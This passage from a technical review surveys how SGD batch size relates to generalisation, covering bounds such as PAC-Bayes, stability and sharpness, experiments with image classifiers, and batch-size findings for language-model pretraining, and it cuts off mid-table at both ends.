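| Rule that smaller batches have smaller gaps | 0.652 | 83% |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.542 | 77% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.526 | 76% |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.452 | 73% |
| Final training loss | 0.440 | 72% |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.380 | 69% |
| Path norm | 0.252 | 63% |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.262 | 37% |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.317 | 34% |
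| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.664 | 17% |

The spectral-norm bound and the distance from the initial weights fail in the same direction as on MNIST. The PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds do better because they depend on how large a random or worst-case change to the weights the network can tolerate, and networks trained with small batches tolerated larger changes. But neither does as well as the simple rule in the first row, which doesn't use the trained network.

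In the last row, runs that needed more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 mostly had smaller gaps, probably because small batches need more steps and also have smaller gaps. Stability bounds that grow with the number of steps have the opposite trend. At a fixed step size, the convex bound (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ, evaluated when the loss reaches 0.1, would put 83% of the pairs in the wrong order, though it doesn't apply to these nonconvex losses.

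Two other rows are reasons for caution. The noise in the sixth row has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and spoils almost a third of the comparisons, so the gaps at different batch sizes probably differed by only one or two points. The final training loss scores 0.440, even though the stopping rule was meant to make it equal in all runs. Small remaining differences in training loss may therefore explain part of the other scores.

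Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) didn't vary the batch size in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, but their criticism of the method applies here. An average score can hide settings in which a measure always fails, and they found at least one such setting for each of their 24 measures. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also discarded comparisons in which the difference in error was within the noise, which left only 8.2% of their comparisons between network widths.

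A measure can also track the generalisation gap well overall and still fail when only the batch size changes. In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) took a trained image transformer and trained it for another 5,000 steps on CIFAR-10, using six step sizes and six batch sizes. A fractal dimension of the training path had an overall rank correlation of 0.61 with the gap. The correlation was 0.93 when only the step size changed but −0.67 when only the batch size did. A newer measure, which tracks how points on the path join into clusters at increasing distances, had correlations of 0.95 for step size and 0.67 for batch size.

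As with the correlations with sharpness, even a high score for batch size may not reflect a causal link. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) found a strong negative correlation between η/b and the gap in classification experiments. Any quantity that falls steadily as η/b rises would therefore correlate positively with the gap.

Scores may not carry over to other set-ups either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing and changed the optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam. On small training sets, the path norm, which sums the products of weights along paths through the network, fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. The PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such changes, but it had nearly the same value for easy and hard data sets.

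### Two PAC-Bayes bounds that disagree

PAC-Bayes bounds normally apply to a network with randomly perturbed weights. In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) derive one for the unperturbed network and compare it with an earlier margin-based bound by Biggs and Guedj. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST with Adam for 100 epochs, three times for each setting, and fitted a power of the batch size, b^α, to test error and to each bound.

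| Quantity | α at step size 0.01 | Change for a tenfold batch | α at step size 0.05 | Change for a tenfold batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | −0.026 | −6% | −0.024 | −5% |
| Margin bound | −0.136 | −27% | −0.237 | −42% |
| Smoothness bound | 0.078 | +20% | −0.152 | −30% |

The test error hardly depended on the batch size. At the smaller step size, the margin bound fell as the batch size grew, while the smoothness bound rose. The margin bound contains the squared distance of the first layer from its initial weights, so its fall fits the pattern that Nagarajan and Kolter found. The smoothness bound also contains measures of flatness, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues suggest that it rose because larger batches led to less flat solutions. Small batches may thus move the weights further from their initial values and also lead to flatter solutions. Whether a bound rises or falls with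 batch size then depends on which of these two effects changes it more.

At the larger step size, both bounds fell as the batch size grew. The smoothness bound fell mostly between b = 200 and b = 500 and was almost constant from 500 to 2,000 (α = 0.009). Since the number of epochs was fixed, a batch ten times larger also meant a tenth as many updates, which could shorten the path even if the noise did not change.

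These curves aren't guarantees, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues computed them as if there were 6 billion training images, 100,000 times as many as MNIST has. With the true number, both bounds equal 1, the trivial value. Each bound also has free parameters, such as the margin, whose best values for 6 billion images may differ from those for the real data. The flatness terms are also estimates, taken from random samples and from the models that training visited, which makes the smoothness bound look better than a certified version would.

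### Estimating stability by retraining

A more direct approach is to replace some training examples, train again and measure the difference. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* for an image transformer on CIFAR-100 and for GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, on digits converted to graphs. They trained each model to convergence, then continued for 500 steps on new data, once with the original examples and once with 50 of them replaced. For each model from the first run, they found the model from the second run with the most similar losses, and they recorded the largest remaining difference. They divided this difference by 50 to get a stability parameter ε per replaced example, and averaged ε over five random seeds.

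Their bound on the expected value of the largest gap along the path is

2√(2 log T / J) + 2Jε,

where T = 500 and J can be any divisor of n. The first term is the price of covering all 500 models on the path, and the second comes from stability.

| Model | Step size | Batch size | ε (× 10⁻⁴) | Measured gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 4.72 | 10.2% | 104.4% |
| Transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 5.52 | 12.8% | 105.2% |
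| Transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 2.16 | 7.2% | 68.5% |
| Transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 2.24 | 6.4% | 68.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 2.56 | 5.5% | 75.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 2.64 | 5.2% | 75.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 0.64 | 4.6% | 47.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 0.80 | 4.8% | 48.6% |

(The step sizes are those in the paper's table of results. Its text gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.)

The bounds are between 8 and 15 times the measured gap, and six of the eight are below 100%. When the step size fell tenfold, ε fell by more than half and the gap shrank in all four comparisons. Doubling the batch size raised the estimate of ε each time, but only by 3% to 25%, which is no larger than the variation between seeds. In three of the four cases, the increase corresponds to less than half an example out of the 500 used to measure the loss. The gap rose in two cases and fell in the other two, so ε predicted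 the direction of its change no better than chance.

The bound barely changes with b because its first term is much larger than the stability term. The reported values for the transformer at the larger step size match J = 50, which makes the first term 99.7 percentage points for both batch sizes, while the stability term rises from 4.7 to 5.5. J = 50 isn't the best choice, because the paper's formula for the best J divides by the cube root of log T when it should multiply by it. With the correct J of about 240 for b = 64, the bound would be about 68% instead of 104%, if n has a suitable divisor. This correction is unpublished.

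The estimate of ε is also optimistic, partly because it uses a limited number of test points, as Tuci and colleagues acknowledge. Their algorithm also averages the loss difference over the examples it checks, whereas the definition requires the worst possible example.

Doubling the batch with the number of steps fixed would raise the burn-in bound for nonconvex losses by 26% if q = 0.5, but wouldn't change the version without a burn-in. We can't tell from increases of 3% to 25%, with this much scatter, which bound fits better. Also, both bounds are for SGD, while Tuci and colleagues used Adam.

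## Experiments with image classifiers: batch size or training schedule?

Researchers have tested the practitioners' claim, mostly with convolutional networks, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that large batches lowered test accuracy by several percentage points, while others found that a better training schedule eliminated the drop. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they held fixed as they increased the batch size, and in whether they retuned the step size.

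Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trace one version of this claim to 1998, when LeCun and colleagues suggested that the noisy updates from training on one example at a time could help a network escape poor local minima. LeCun and colleagues also noted that training usually stops long before it reaches any minimum.

Several of the papers confusingly use "generalisation gap" to mean the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training. Stability bounds limit a different quantity, the gap between training and test performance, which few of these papers report.

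### Training until the loss stops falling

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the question with six networks. Two were fully connected, trained on MNIST and speech sounds (TIMIT), and four were convolutional, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared a batch size of b = 256 with one of 10% of the training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. They trained each network with Adam until the loss stopped improving. In the table, the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

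| Network and data | Test accuracy, b = 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Gap, b = 256 | Gap, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 36.0 | 38.9 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 19.9 | 22.4 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 50.0 | 53.4 |
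| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 36.0 | 41.8 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the lower test accuracy mostly reflects a wider gap between training and test accuracy. TIMIT was the only case where a worse fit to the training data explained a substantial part of the drop in test accuracy, about a third.

The large-batch solutions were also much sharper. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small box around each solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For the shallow CIFAR-10 network, sharpness was 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones, so a slight change in the weights could raise a loss near zero to about 7. Across the six networks, the large-batch value was about 9 to 220 times higher.

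In another experiment, training began with small batches and switched to large ones. Switching after only a few epochs gave no improvement over using large batches alone. Switching later gave good test accuracy and low sharpness, which suggests that training had by then reached a region it would not leave with large batches.

Shallue and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the comparison. The step size was the same for both batch sizes, so on CIFAR the ratio η/b was about 20 times smaller for the large batches. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity by its mean and variance over the current batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples in its batch, so changing the batch size changes the function that training minimises. (The stability proofs don't allow for this at all, since they assume a loss f(w; z) that depends on one example.)

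It is also hard to know when the loss has really stopped improving. Even on MNIST, Shallue and colleagues needed millions of steps with small batches, or thousands of epochs with large ones, before performance levelled off.

### Equal numbers of updates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tried to remove these differences one at a time. They trained six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using SGD with momentum, and compared a batch of 128 (256 for one network) with a batch of 4,096. When trained for the same number of epochs, a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 92.83% validation accuracy with the small batch and 86.10% with the large one.

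1. Multiplying the step size by the square root of the increase in batch size raised the large-batch result to 89.30%.
2. Computing the batch-normalisation statistics over groups of 128 examples, which they call ghost batch normalisation, raised it to 90.50%.
3. Training for as many updates as the small-batch run raised it to 93.07%.

Averaged over the six networks, the large batch trailed the small batch by 5.9 points at first, 3.0 after the first change and 1.9 after the second. After the third, it led by 0.6 points. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the problem was the small number of updates, not the batch size.

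The experiment is compatible with a benefit from gradient noise, because square-root scaling with equal numbers of updates keeps the total noise about the same. Hoffer and colleagues chose the scaling rule for this reason, and they got similar results when they multiplied each example's gradient by random noise in place of the scaling rule. The remedy also takes much more computing, since a batch of 4,096 needs 32 times as many gradient computations as a batch of 128 for the same number of updates.

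This remedy makes both the sum of the step sizes and the smooth convex stability bound √32, or about 5.7, times as large, even though it closed the difference in accuracy. The bound doesn't apply to these networks, but even if it did, these results wouldn't refute it, because Hoffer and colleagues report only validation accuracy for these comparisons.

Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their initial values. During the first phase of training, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates for every batch size, much more slowly than the square-root growth of a free random walk. For a fixed number of epochs, small batches take more updates and so usually end further away. Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch ones. This helps explain why bounds that grow with distance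 from the initial weights are larger for small batches.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, but kept the step size fixed. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, with batch sizes up to the full training set. After 10,000 updates, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. With a step size of 1 and batches below about 10, the updates were too noisy for the network to train.

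Smith and Le believed that the noise has an optimal strength, so they expected the best batch size to be proportional to the step size and to the number of training examples. In their experiments, the best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 examples.

Those two results could also arise because a particular number of epochs works best. When Smith and Le varied the step size, they ran 10,000/η updates, so a best batch size proportional to η always corresponds to the same number of epochs. The same is true when the best b grows in proportion to n and the number of updates is fixed. A third experiment favours the noise explanation, which predicts that the best batch size grows like 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the momentum coefficient. The best batch size did grow this way with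 the number of updates fixed, so the best number of epochs was not constant.

The study reports test accuracy and test loss, not the generalisation gap. It found no advantage for small batches in linear models, whose loss is convex. This agrees with the theory for smooth convex losses.

### Equal epochs and linear scaling

People who use large batches to save time usually keep the number of epochs fixed and rely on linear scaling of the step size, which early results only partly supported. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that Krizhevsky used linear scaling in 2014 to train the image classifier AlexNet with a batch size of about 1,000, losing about 1% in accuracy. Above a batch size of about 2,000, the larger step sizes made training diverge.

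Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, extended linear scaling to much larger batches on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, for 90 epochs using SGD with momentum, and always computed batch-normalisation statistics over 32 images. Training for 90 epochs takes about 450,000 updates with a batch of 256 and about 14,000 with a batch of 8,192.

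The main difficulty came at the start of training, when the weights change quickly and a large step can do lasting damage. Goyal and colleagues therefore used warm-up, which begins with a small step size. Gradual warm-up raises the step size from 0.1 to its full value over the first five epochs. Constant warm-up keeps it at 0.1 for five epochs, then raises it to the full value at once.

| Batch size | Step size | Warm-up | Validation error |
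|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | None | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root scaling) | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | Constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear scaling) | Gradual | 23.74% |

With gradual warm-up, the large batch came within 0.14 points of the small one, and training time fell from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256. Halving or doubling the step size of 3.2 gave worse results.

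The three scaling rules rank in the same order as in the worked convex example for a fixed number of epochs. In that example, the run with the smallest stability bound also had the largest bound on overall error.

Goyal and colleagues' study is one of the few that also report training error. Without warm-up, large-batch training error was about 2.1 points higher than for b = 256, but validation error was only 1.2 points higher, so the gap between training and validation error was narrower. With gradual warm-up, both error curves closely matched the small-batch ones. From a batch size of about 16,000, validation error rose, and training error was also higher throughout. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches on ImageNet mainly cause optimisation problems rather than poor generalisation.

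Masters and Luschi (2018), in *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained for the same number of epochs at every batch size and reached a very different practical conclusion. They trained a reduced AlexNet and residual networks with 8, 20 and 32 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each batch size they tried a wide range of ratios η/b. They did not use momentum because its best value depends on the batch size.

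In the summary of the main architectures, the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 always came from batches of 32 or fewer, and often from batches of 2 to 8. On ImageNet it came from batches of 16 to 64. A 32-layer network without batch normalisation learned CIFAR-10 only with batches of 2, 4 or 8, and every run with batches of 16 to 2,048 failed to converge. Warm-up helped larger batches, but they still did worse than smaller ones.

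Masters and Luschi's explanation is about optimisation. With η/b fixed, eight updates with b = 4 compute their gradients at eight successive points, whereas one update with b = 32 computes all its gradients at the first point, so most of them are out of date. This is why training with large batches worked over a smaller range of η/b, and why the best value often worked only with small batches. Masters and Luschi report test accuracy, so their results can't separate this effect from a change in the generalisation gap.

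Masters and Luschi trained without momentum, which probably explains part of their disagreement with Goyal and colleagues. Shallue and colleagues found that momentum makes no difference to training speed at small batch sizes, but that with momentum, increasing the batch size continues to reduce the number of training steps up to much larger batches. The advantage Masters and Luschi found for very small batches therefore depends partly on their use of plain SGD.

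He and colleagues also trained without momentum, to support their bound containing b/η. They trained ResNet-110 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pairing each of 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 with each of 20 constant step sizes from 0.01 to 0.20, so b/η varied by a factor of 400. This gave 400 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, or 1,600 in total, each trained for 200 epochs. The rank correlation between b/η and test accuracy was between −0.94 and −0.98 for all four combinations.

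Training error was close to zero in all the networks, so differences in test accuracy are mostly differences in the generalisation gap. For 200 epochs, the convex stability bound is proportional to η/b, so it would rank these networks in almost the reverse of the observed order. But the correlation isn't clean evidence that noise reduces the gap. With a fixed number of epochs, η/b is also proportional to the sum of the step sizes, so the networks with more noise also trained for longer in that sense. Each network's accuracy is its highest on the test set at any epoch, which makes it slightly optimistic.

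The data also contain signs of an optimal ratio like the one Smith and Le described. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, larger steps were associated with higher accuracy at most batch sizes, but at b = 16 the correlation between step size and accuracy was −0.80, so more noise was harmful. The advantage of small batches was also much less consistent at the largest step size, where the correlation between batch size and accuracy was −0.57 instead of −0.99.

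### Retuning at every batch size

A rule that sets the step size from the batch size, such as linear scaling, can favour the batch size used for the original tuning. Shallue and colleagues therefore tuned the step size, momentum and any decay schedule separately for each batch size, usually with 100 trials. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, data set and optimiser, including image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

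These experiments mainly measured the number of steps needed to reach a chosen validation error. For every problem, doubling the batch size at first halved this number, then reduced it by less and less, and eventually did not reduce it at all. The best step size did not consistently scale with either the batch size or its square root. Curves based on training error looked much the same as those based on validation error, which suggests that batch size mostly affected how quickly the networks trained.

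The batch size that gave the best final model depended on the training budget. With a fixed number of steps, larger batches gave lower validation error because they processed more examples. With a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches gave lower validation error because they took more steps. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the differences were very small when training ran long enough for performance to level off. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches necessarily make models worse. They report validation error at the best point of training, which leaves out any later overfitting and doesn't measure the generalisation gap.

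In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) then tested larger batches under the same two budgets. They trained a 16-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and computed batch-normalisation statistics over 64 examples whatever the batch size. For each batch size, they tried a range of step sizes, running each 15 times and averaging the best 12 runs.

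For a fixed 200 epochs, plain SGD gave the same test accuracy for all batch sizes up to about 512 and lower accuracy beyond that. The best step size was proportional to the batch size up to the same point and then stopped growing. With momentum, larger batches reduced accuracy less. Training loss followed a similar pattern, so this comparison can't show whether noise improves generalisation.

The comparison with a fixed number of steps is more informative. All runs used momentum and took 9,765 updates. The last column gives the best effective step size, η/(1 − μ), divided by the batch size.

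| Batch size | Epochs | Training loss | Test accuracy | Effective step size / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% | 0.0156 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% | 0.0078 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% | 0.0010 |

Up to b = 2,048, larger batches improved both training loss and test accuracy, as Shallue and colleagues had found. At b = 16,384, training loss was a third of its value at b = 2,048, but test accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The generalisation gap must therefore have widened, although the paper doesn't report training accuracy. Too many passes over the data can't fully explain the drop in test accuracy, because shorter runs with b = 16,384 did no better.

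This result holds after retuning and can't be due to optimisation error, so it is stronger evidence for the practitioners' claim than the earlier comparisons. But it also limits the claim, because the best batch size was 2,048 and accuracy was almost as high at 8,192, far above the sizes that Masters and Luschi recommend. The noise scale alone doesn't explain how the runs rank in accuracy. The run with b = 8,192 was 2.1 points more accurate than the run with b = 16,384, although its noise scale was only a quarter as large. This may be an accident of tuning, since the best step size at b = 8,192 is out of line with those at neighbouring batch sizes. Smith and colleagues also expect η/b to govern training only when the step size is well below the limit set by sharpness.

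A wider gap at a fixed number of steps also matches the direction of the burn-in bound for nonconvex losses, which rises with b. But that bound stops rising at moderate batch sizes (100 in the worked example), while accuracy here began to fall only above 2,048.

Smith and colleagues found separate evidence that noise helps generalisation by fixing the batch size at 64 and training for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. As training became longer, the step size that minimised training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that maximised test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. When they tuned the initial and final step sizes separately, the best initial step size was larger for test accuracy than for training loss, while the best final step size was smaller. The benefit of noise therefore seems to arise early in training, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiment with switching batch sizes. Smith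 and colleagues tuned on the test set and caution that their conclusions hold only for their schedule and architectures.

### Explicit regularisation in place of noise

If noise helps by discouraging solutions that fit the training data too closely, other forms of regularisation might give large batches the same benefit, and several of these studies found that they can.

Keskar and colleagues trained their four convolutional networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images. With this data augmentation, the large-batch networks were 1.1 and 1.5 points less accurate than the small-batch ones in two cases, and 0.4 and 2.8 points more accurate in the other two. The large-batch solutions remained sharp. The large-batch deep CIFAR-10 network had a sharpness of 469 and a test accuracy of 90.26%, compared with 9 and 89.24% for the small-batch network trained without augmentation. Low sharpness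 was therefore not necessary for good accuracy. Smith and Le likewise found that a penalty on the squared size of the weights removed much of the difference between full-batch and small-batch training.

Shallue and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give every wrong class a small probability. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it lowered validation error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. Without it, no batch size above 16,384 reached their target error of 25% within the training budget. They confirmed that label smoothing reduced overfitting at large batch sizes, so this experiment concerns the generalisation gap.

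The choice of regulariser matters. Shallue and colleagues tried a stronger weight penalty and Gaussian gradient noise before label smoothing, but neither controlled the overfitting. Hoffer and colleagues had no success with noisy labels or with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They argue that the noise these methods produce differs in structure from the noise of small batches.

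In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They matched the test accuracy of a strong SGD baseline by adding explicit regularisation, including a penalty on the size of the gradients. Small batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this data set. This is consistent with the result of Smith and colleagues, who kept the regularisation the same at every batch size. Batch noise can improve a given training recipe even if another recipe does as well without it.

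Recent experiments with Adam also disagree. Very large batches were clearly harmful in Tang and colleagues' (2025) experiments on CIFAR-10, but not in Lemire Paquin and colleagues' (2026) experiments on MNIST. Tang and colleagues mention architecture and normalisation as factors, and the results with label smoothing and data augmentation suggest that regularisation may also affect how much large batches harm a network.

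## Language models trained once or many times on the same data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. Developers have usually pre-trained these models with a single pass over a very large collection of text, whereas most of the image classifiers in the last section were trained on each picture dozens or hundreds of times. Batch size mainly affects optimisation when there is a single pass, but it can also affect how far the model overfits when there are many.

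### A single pass

Developers usually record the training loss on each batch just before the update. In a single pass, the model hasn't yet trained on that batch, so the batch's average loss is an unbiased estimate of F(wₜ), the expected loss on new data. Apart from noise and duplicated text, the training curve therefore shows expected loss, and a batch size that lowers the curve gives a better model.

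Gradient noise could still be useful in a single pass, because the loss isn't convex and noise might lead training to a better region. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this by training the same networks on fresh and on repeated data. The networks were the language model GPT-2-small, trained on web text, and an 18-layer image classifier, trained on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. With repeated data, the test loss fell faster at first for larger batches but levelled off at a higher value than for small ones. With fresh data, larger batches consistently gave a lower loss after the same number of updates.

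Vyas and colleagues also enlarged the batch partway through single-pass runs. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, with a delay for the language model. If noise from small batches had led training to a different region, the curves would probably not have matched. The researchers conclude that the only benefit of small batches in a single pass is saving computation. Weight decay improved some of their single-pass runs, so regularisation can help even without repeated data.

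*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) draws the same contrast. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a fixed number of epochs, small batches had the highest training loss and the lowest test loss.

### Critical batch size

Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of updates. The critical batch size is instead roughly the largest batch that reaches the same loss as smaller batches on the same amount of text, provided that the learning rate is adjusted to suit it.

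McCandlish and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. They found that the number of updates T and the number of examples C = Tb needed to reach a given loss roughly satisfy

(C/C_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1,

where C_min is the least data that any batch size needs and T_min is the smallest number of updates. Substituting T = C/b gives C = C_min + b · T_min. They set the critical batch size at C_min/T_min, where training needs twice the minimum of both. If C_min is 1 million sequences of text and T_min is 1,000 updates, the critical batch size is 1,000:

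| Batch size | Sequences needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 million | 1,100 |

Measuring this curve takes many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues proposed an estimate that takes less compute. It is the ratio of gradient variance to squared gradient length, which also appears in the gradient-diversity limit. They call it the gradient noise scale, but it is different from the ratio η/b. When the batch size equals the gradient noise scale, the noise in the batch gradient is as large as the gradient itself. The estimate assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, and neither assumption holds for language models.

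Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They defined it as the largest batch whose loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. They took saved checkpoints of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each checkpoint for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, increasing the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. For both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The estimate from gradient variance was too low by several orders of magnitude.

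These measurements suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. Merrill and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch size after 168 billion and again after 503 billion. They reduced the learning rate to zero over a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

| Batch size | Updates saved | Loss before the final stage | Loss after it |
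|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The final losses differ by less than 0.01, the threshold below which Merrill and colleagues had treated losses as equal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that increasing the batch size during training reduces the number of updates than that it improves the model.

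### When small batches need more data

In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that a larger batch can need less data to reach a given loss when the learning rate stays constant for most of training, as it now often does. This contradicts the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, in which a larger batch always needs more data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss early in training, but more later on. For each target loss, they estimate a minimum batch size, below which training never reaches that loss, and an optimal batch size, which needs the least data. Both increase as the target loss falls.

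Zhao and colleagues' convex bound on the optimisation error, D²/(ηT) + ησ²/b, behaves the same way. At a fixed step size, it can reach ε only if the batch size exceeds ησ²/ε, because otherwise the noise term alone is at least ε. Solving for T and minimising C = Tb gives an optimal batch size of 2ησ²/ε, which is twice the minimum, and both grow as ε shrinks.

However, if the step size can grow in proportion to the batch size, the same bound gives no reason to prefer one batch size to another until the step size reaches the limit set by the loss's smoothness. This comparison is unpublished, and the bound covers only convex losses. But Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for all batch sizes, so their small batches may have needed more data only because that rate was too high for them.

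Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, show that a similar formula describes actual pre-training well. The formula has a constant, a term that depends on model size, a term that falls with the number of updates and a noise term that falls as the batch grows. They fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict the test losses of runs with up to 1,000 times as much computation, including how those losses changed with batch size. The formula has no separate term for overfitting. To work for small batches, it needed a correction for normalisation layers, which lower the effective learning rate.

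### Very small batches and retuned optimisers

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found that all four optimisers they tried did best with the smallest batch, although many practitioners consider very small batches unstable for language models. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, and tuned the learning rate and the decay rates β₁ and β₂ for each batch size. The differences between optimisers grew with batch size.

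The setting that mattered most for Adam was β₂, the decay rate of its running average of squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, the weight of a past gradient halves in about 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences at b = 512 but fewer than 14 at b = 1, where the average becomes very noisy. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens by changing β₂ to β₂^(b′/b) when the batch size changes from b to b′, so 0.95 at b = 512 becomes 0.9999 at b = 1. Xiao had earlier kept β₂ at 0.95 and found that batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated this experiment with the new rule, the small batches did as well as the larger ones.

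The advantage of small batches was less clear for larger models. With 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with b = 1 beat a standard AdamW recipe with b = 512, and plain SGD with b = 1 matched it, but Marek and colleagues had not tuned the AdamW recipe. When they tuned the learning rate for each optimiser with 124 million parameters, Adam with b = 1 only matched AdamW with b = 512, and SGD did slightly worse. Training with small batches was still much less sensitive to poor settings. Marek and colleagues suggest this is because large batches need large steps, whose effect depends on the shape of the loss further from the current parameters.

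The best optimiser also depends on batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size, always training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. (Both use gradient statistics for whole weight matrices, whereas Adam treats each weight separately.)

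They also investigated why large batches do worse. Midway through a run, they raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and increased the learning rate by the square root of that factor. The loss was then higher than in a run that kept the small batches. Using small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the difference. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. In their quadratic model of training, the best step size grows roughly in proportion to the batch size b in directions where curvature is high relative to noise, and like √b elsewhere, so no single scaling rule suits every direction.

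These comparisons are about how efficiently training uses a fixed amount of fresh text, and even by that measure a smaller batch isn't always better. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models using AdamW, one with b = 128 and the other with b = 256. They doubled the length of the main stages of training for the smaller batch so that both runs processed about the same amount of text.

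| Parameters | Batch size | Pre-training loss | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
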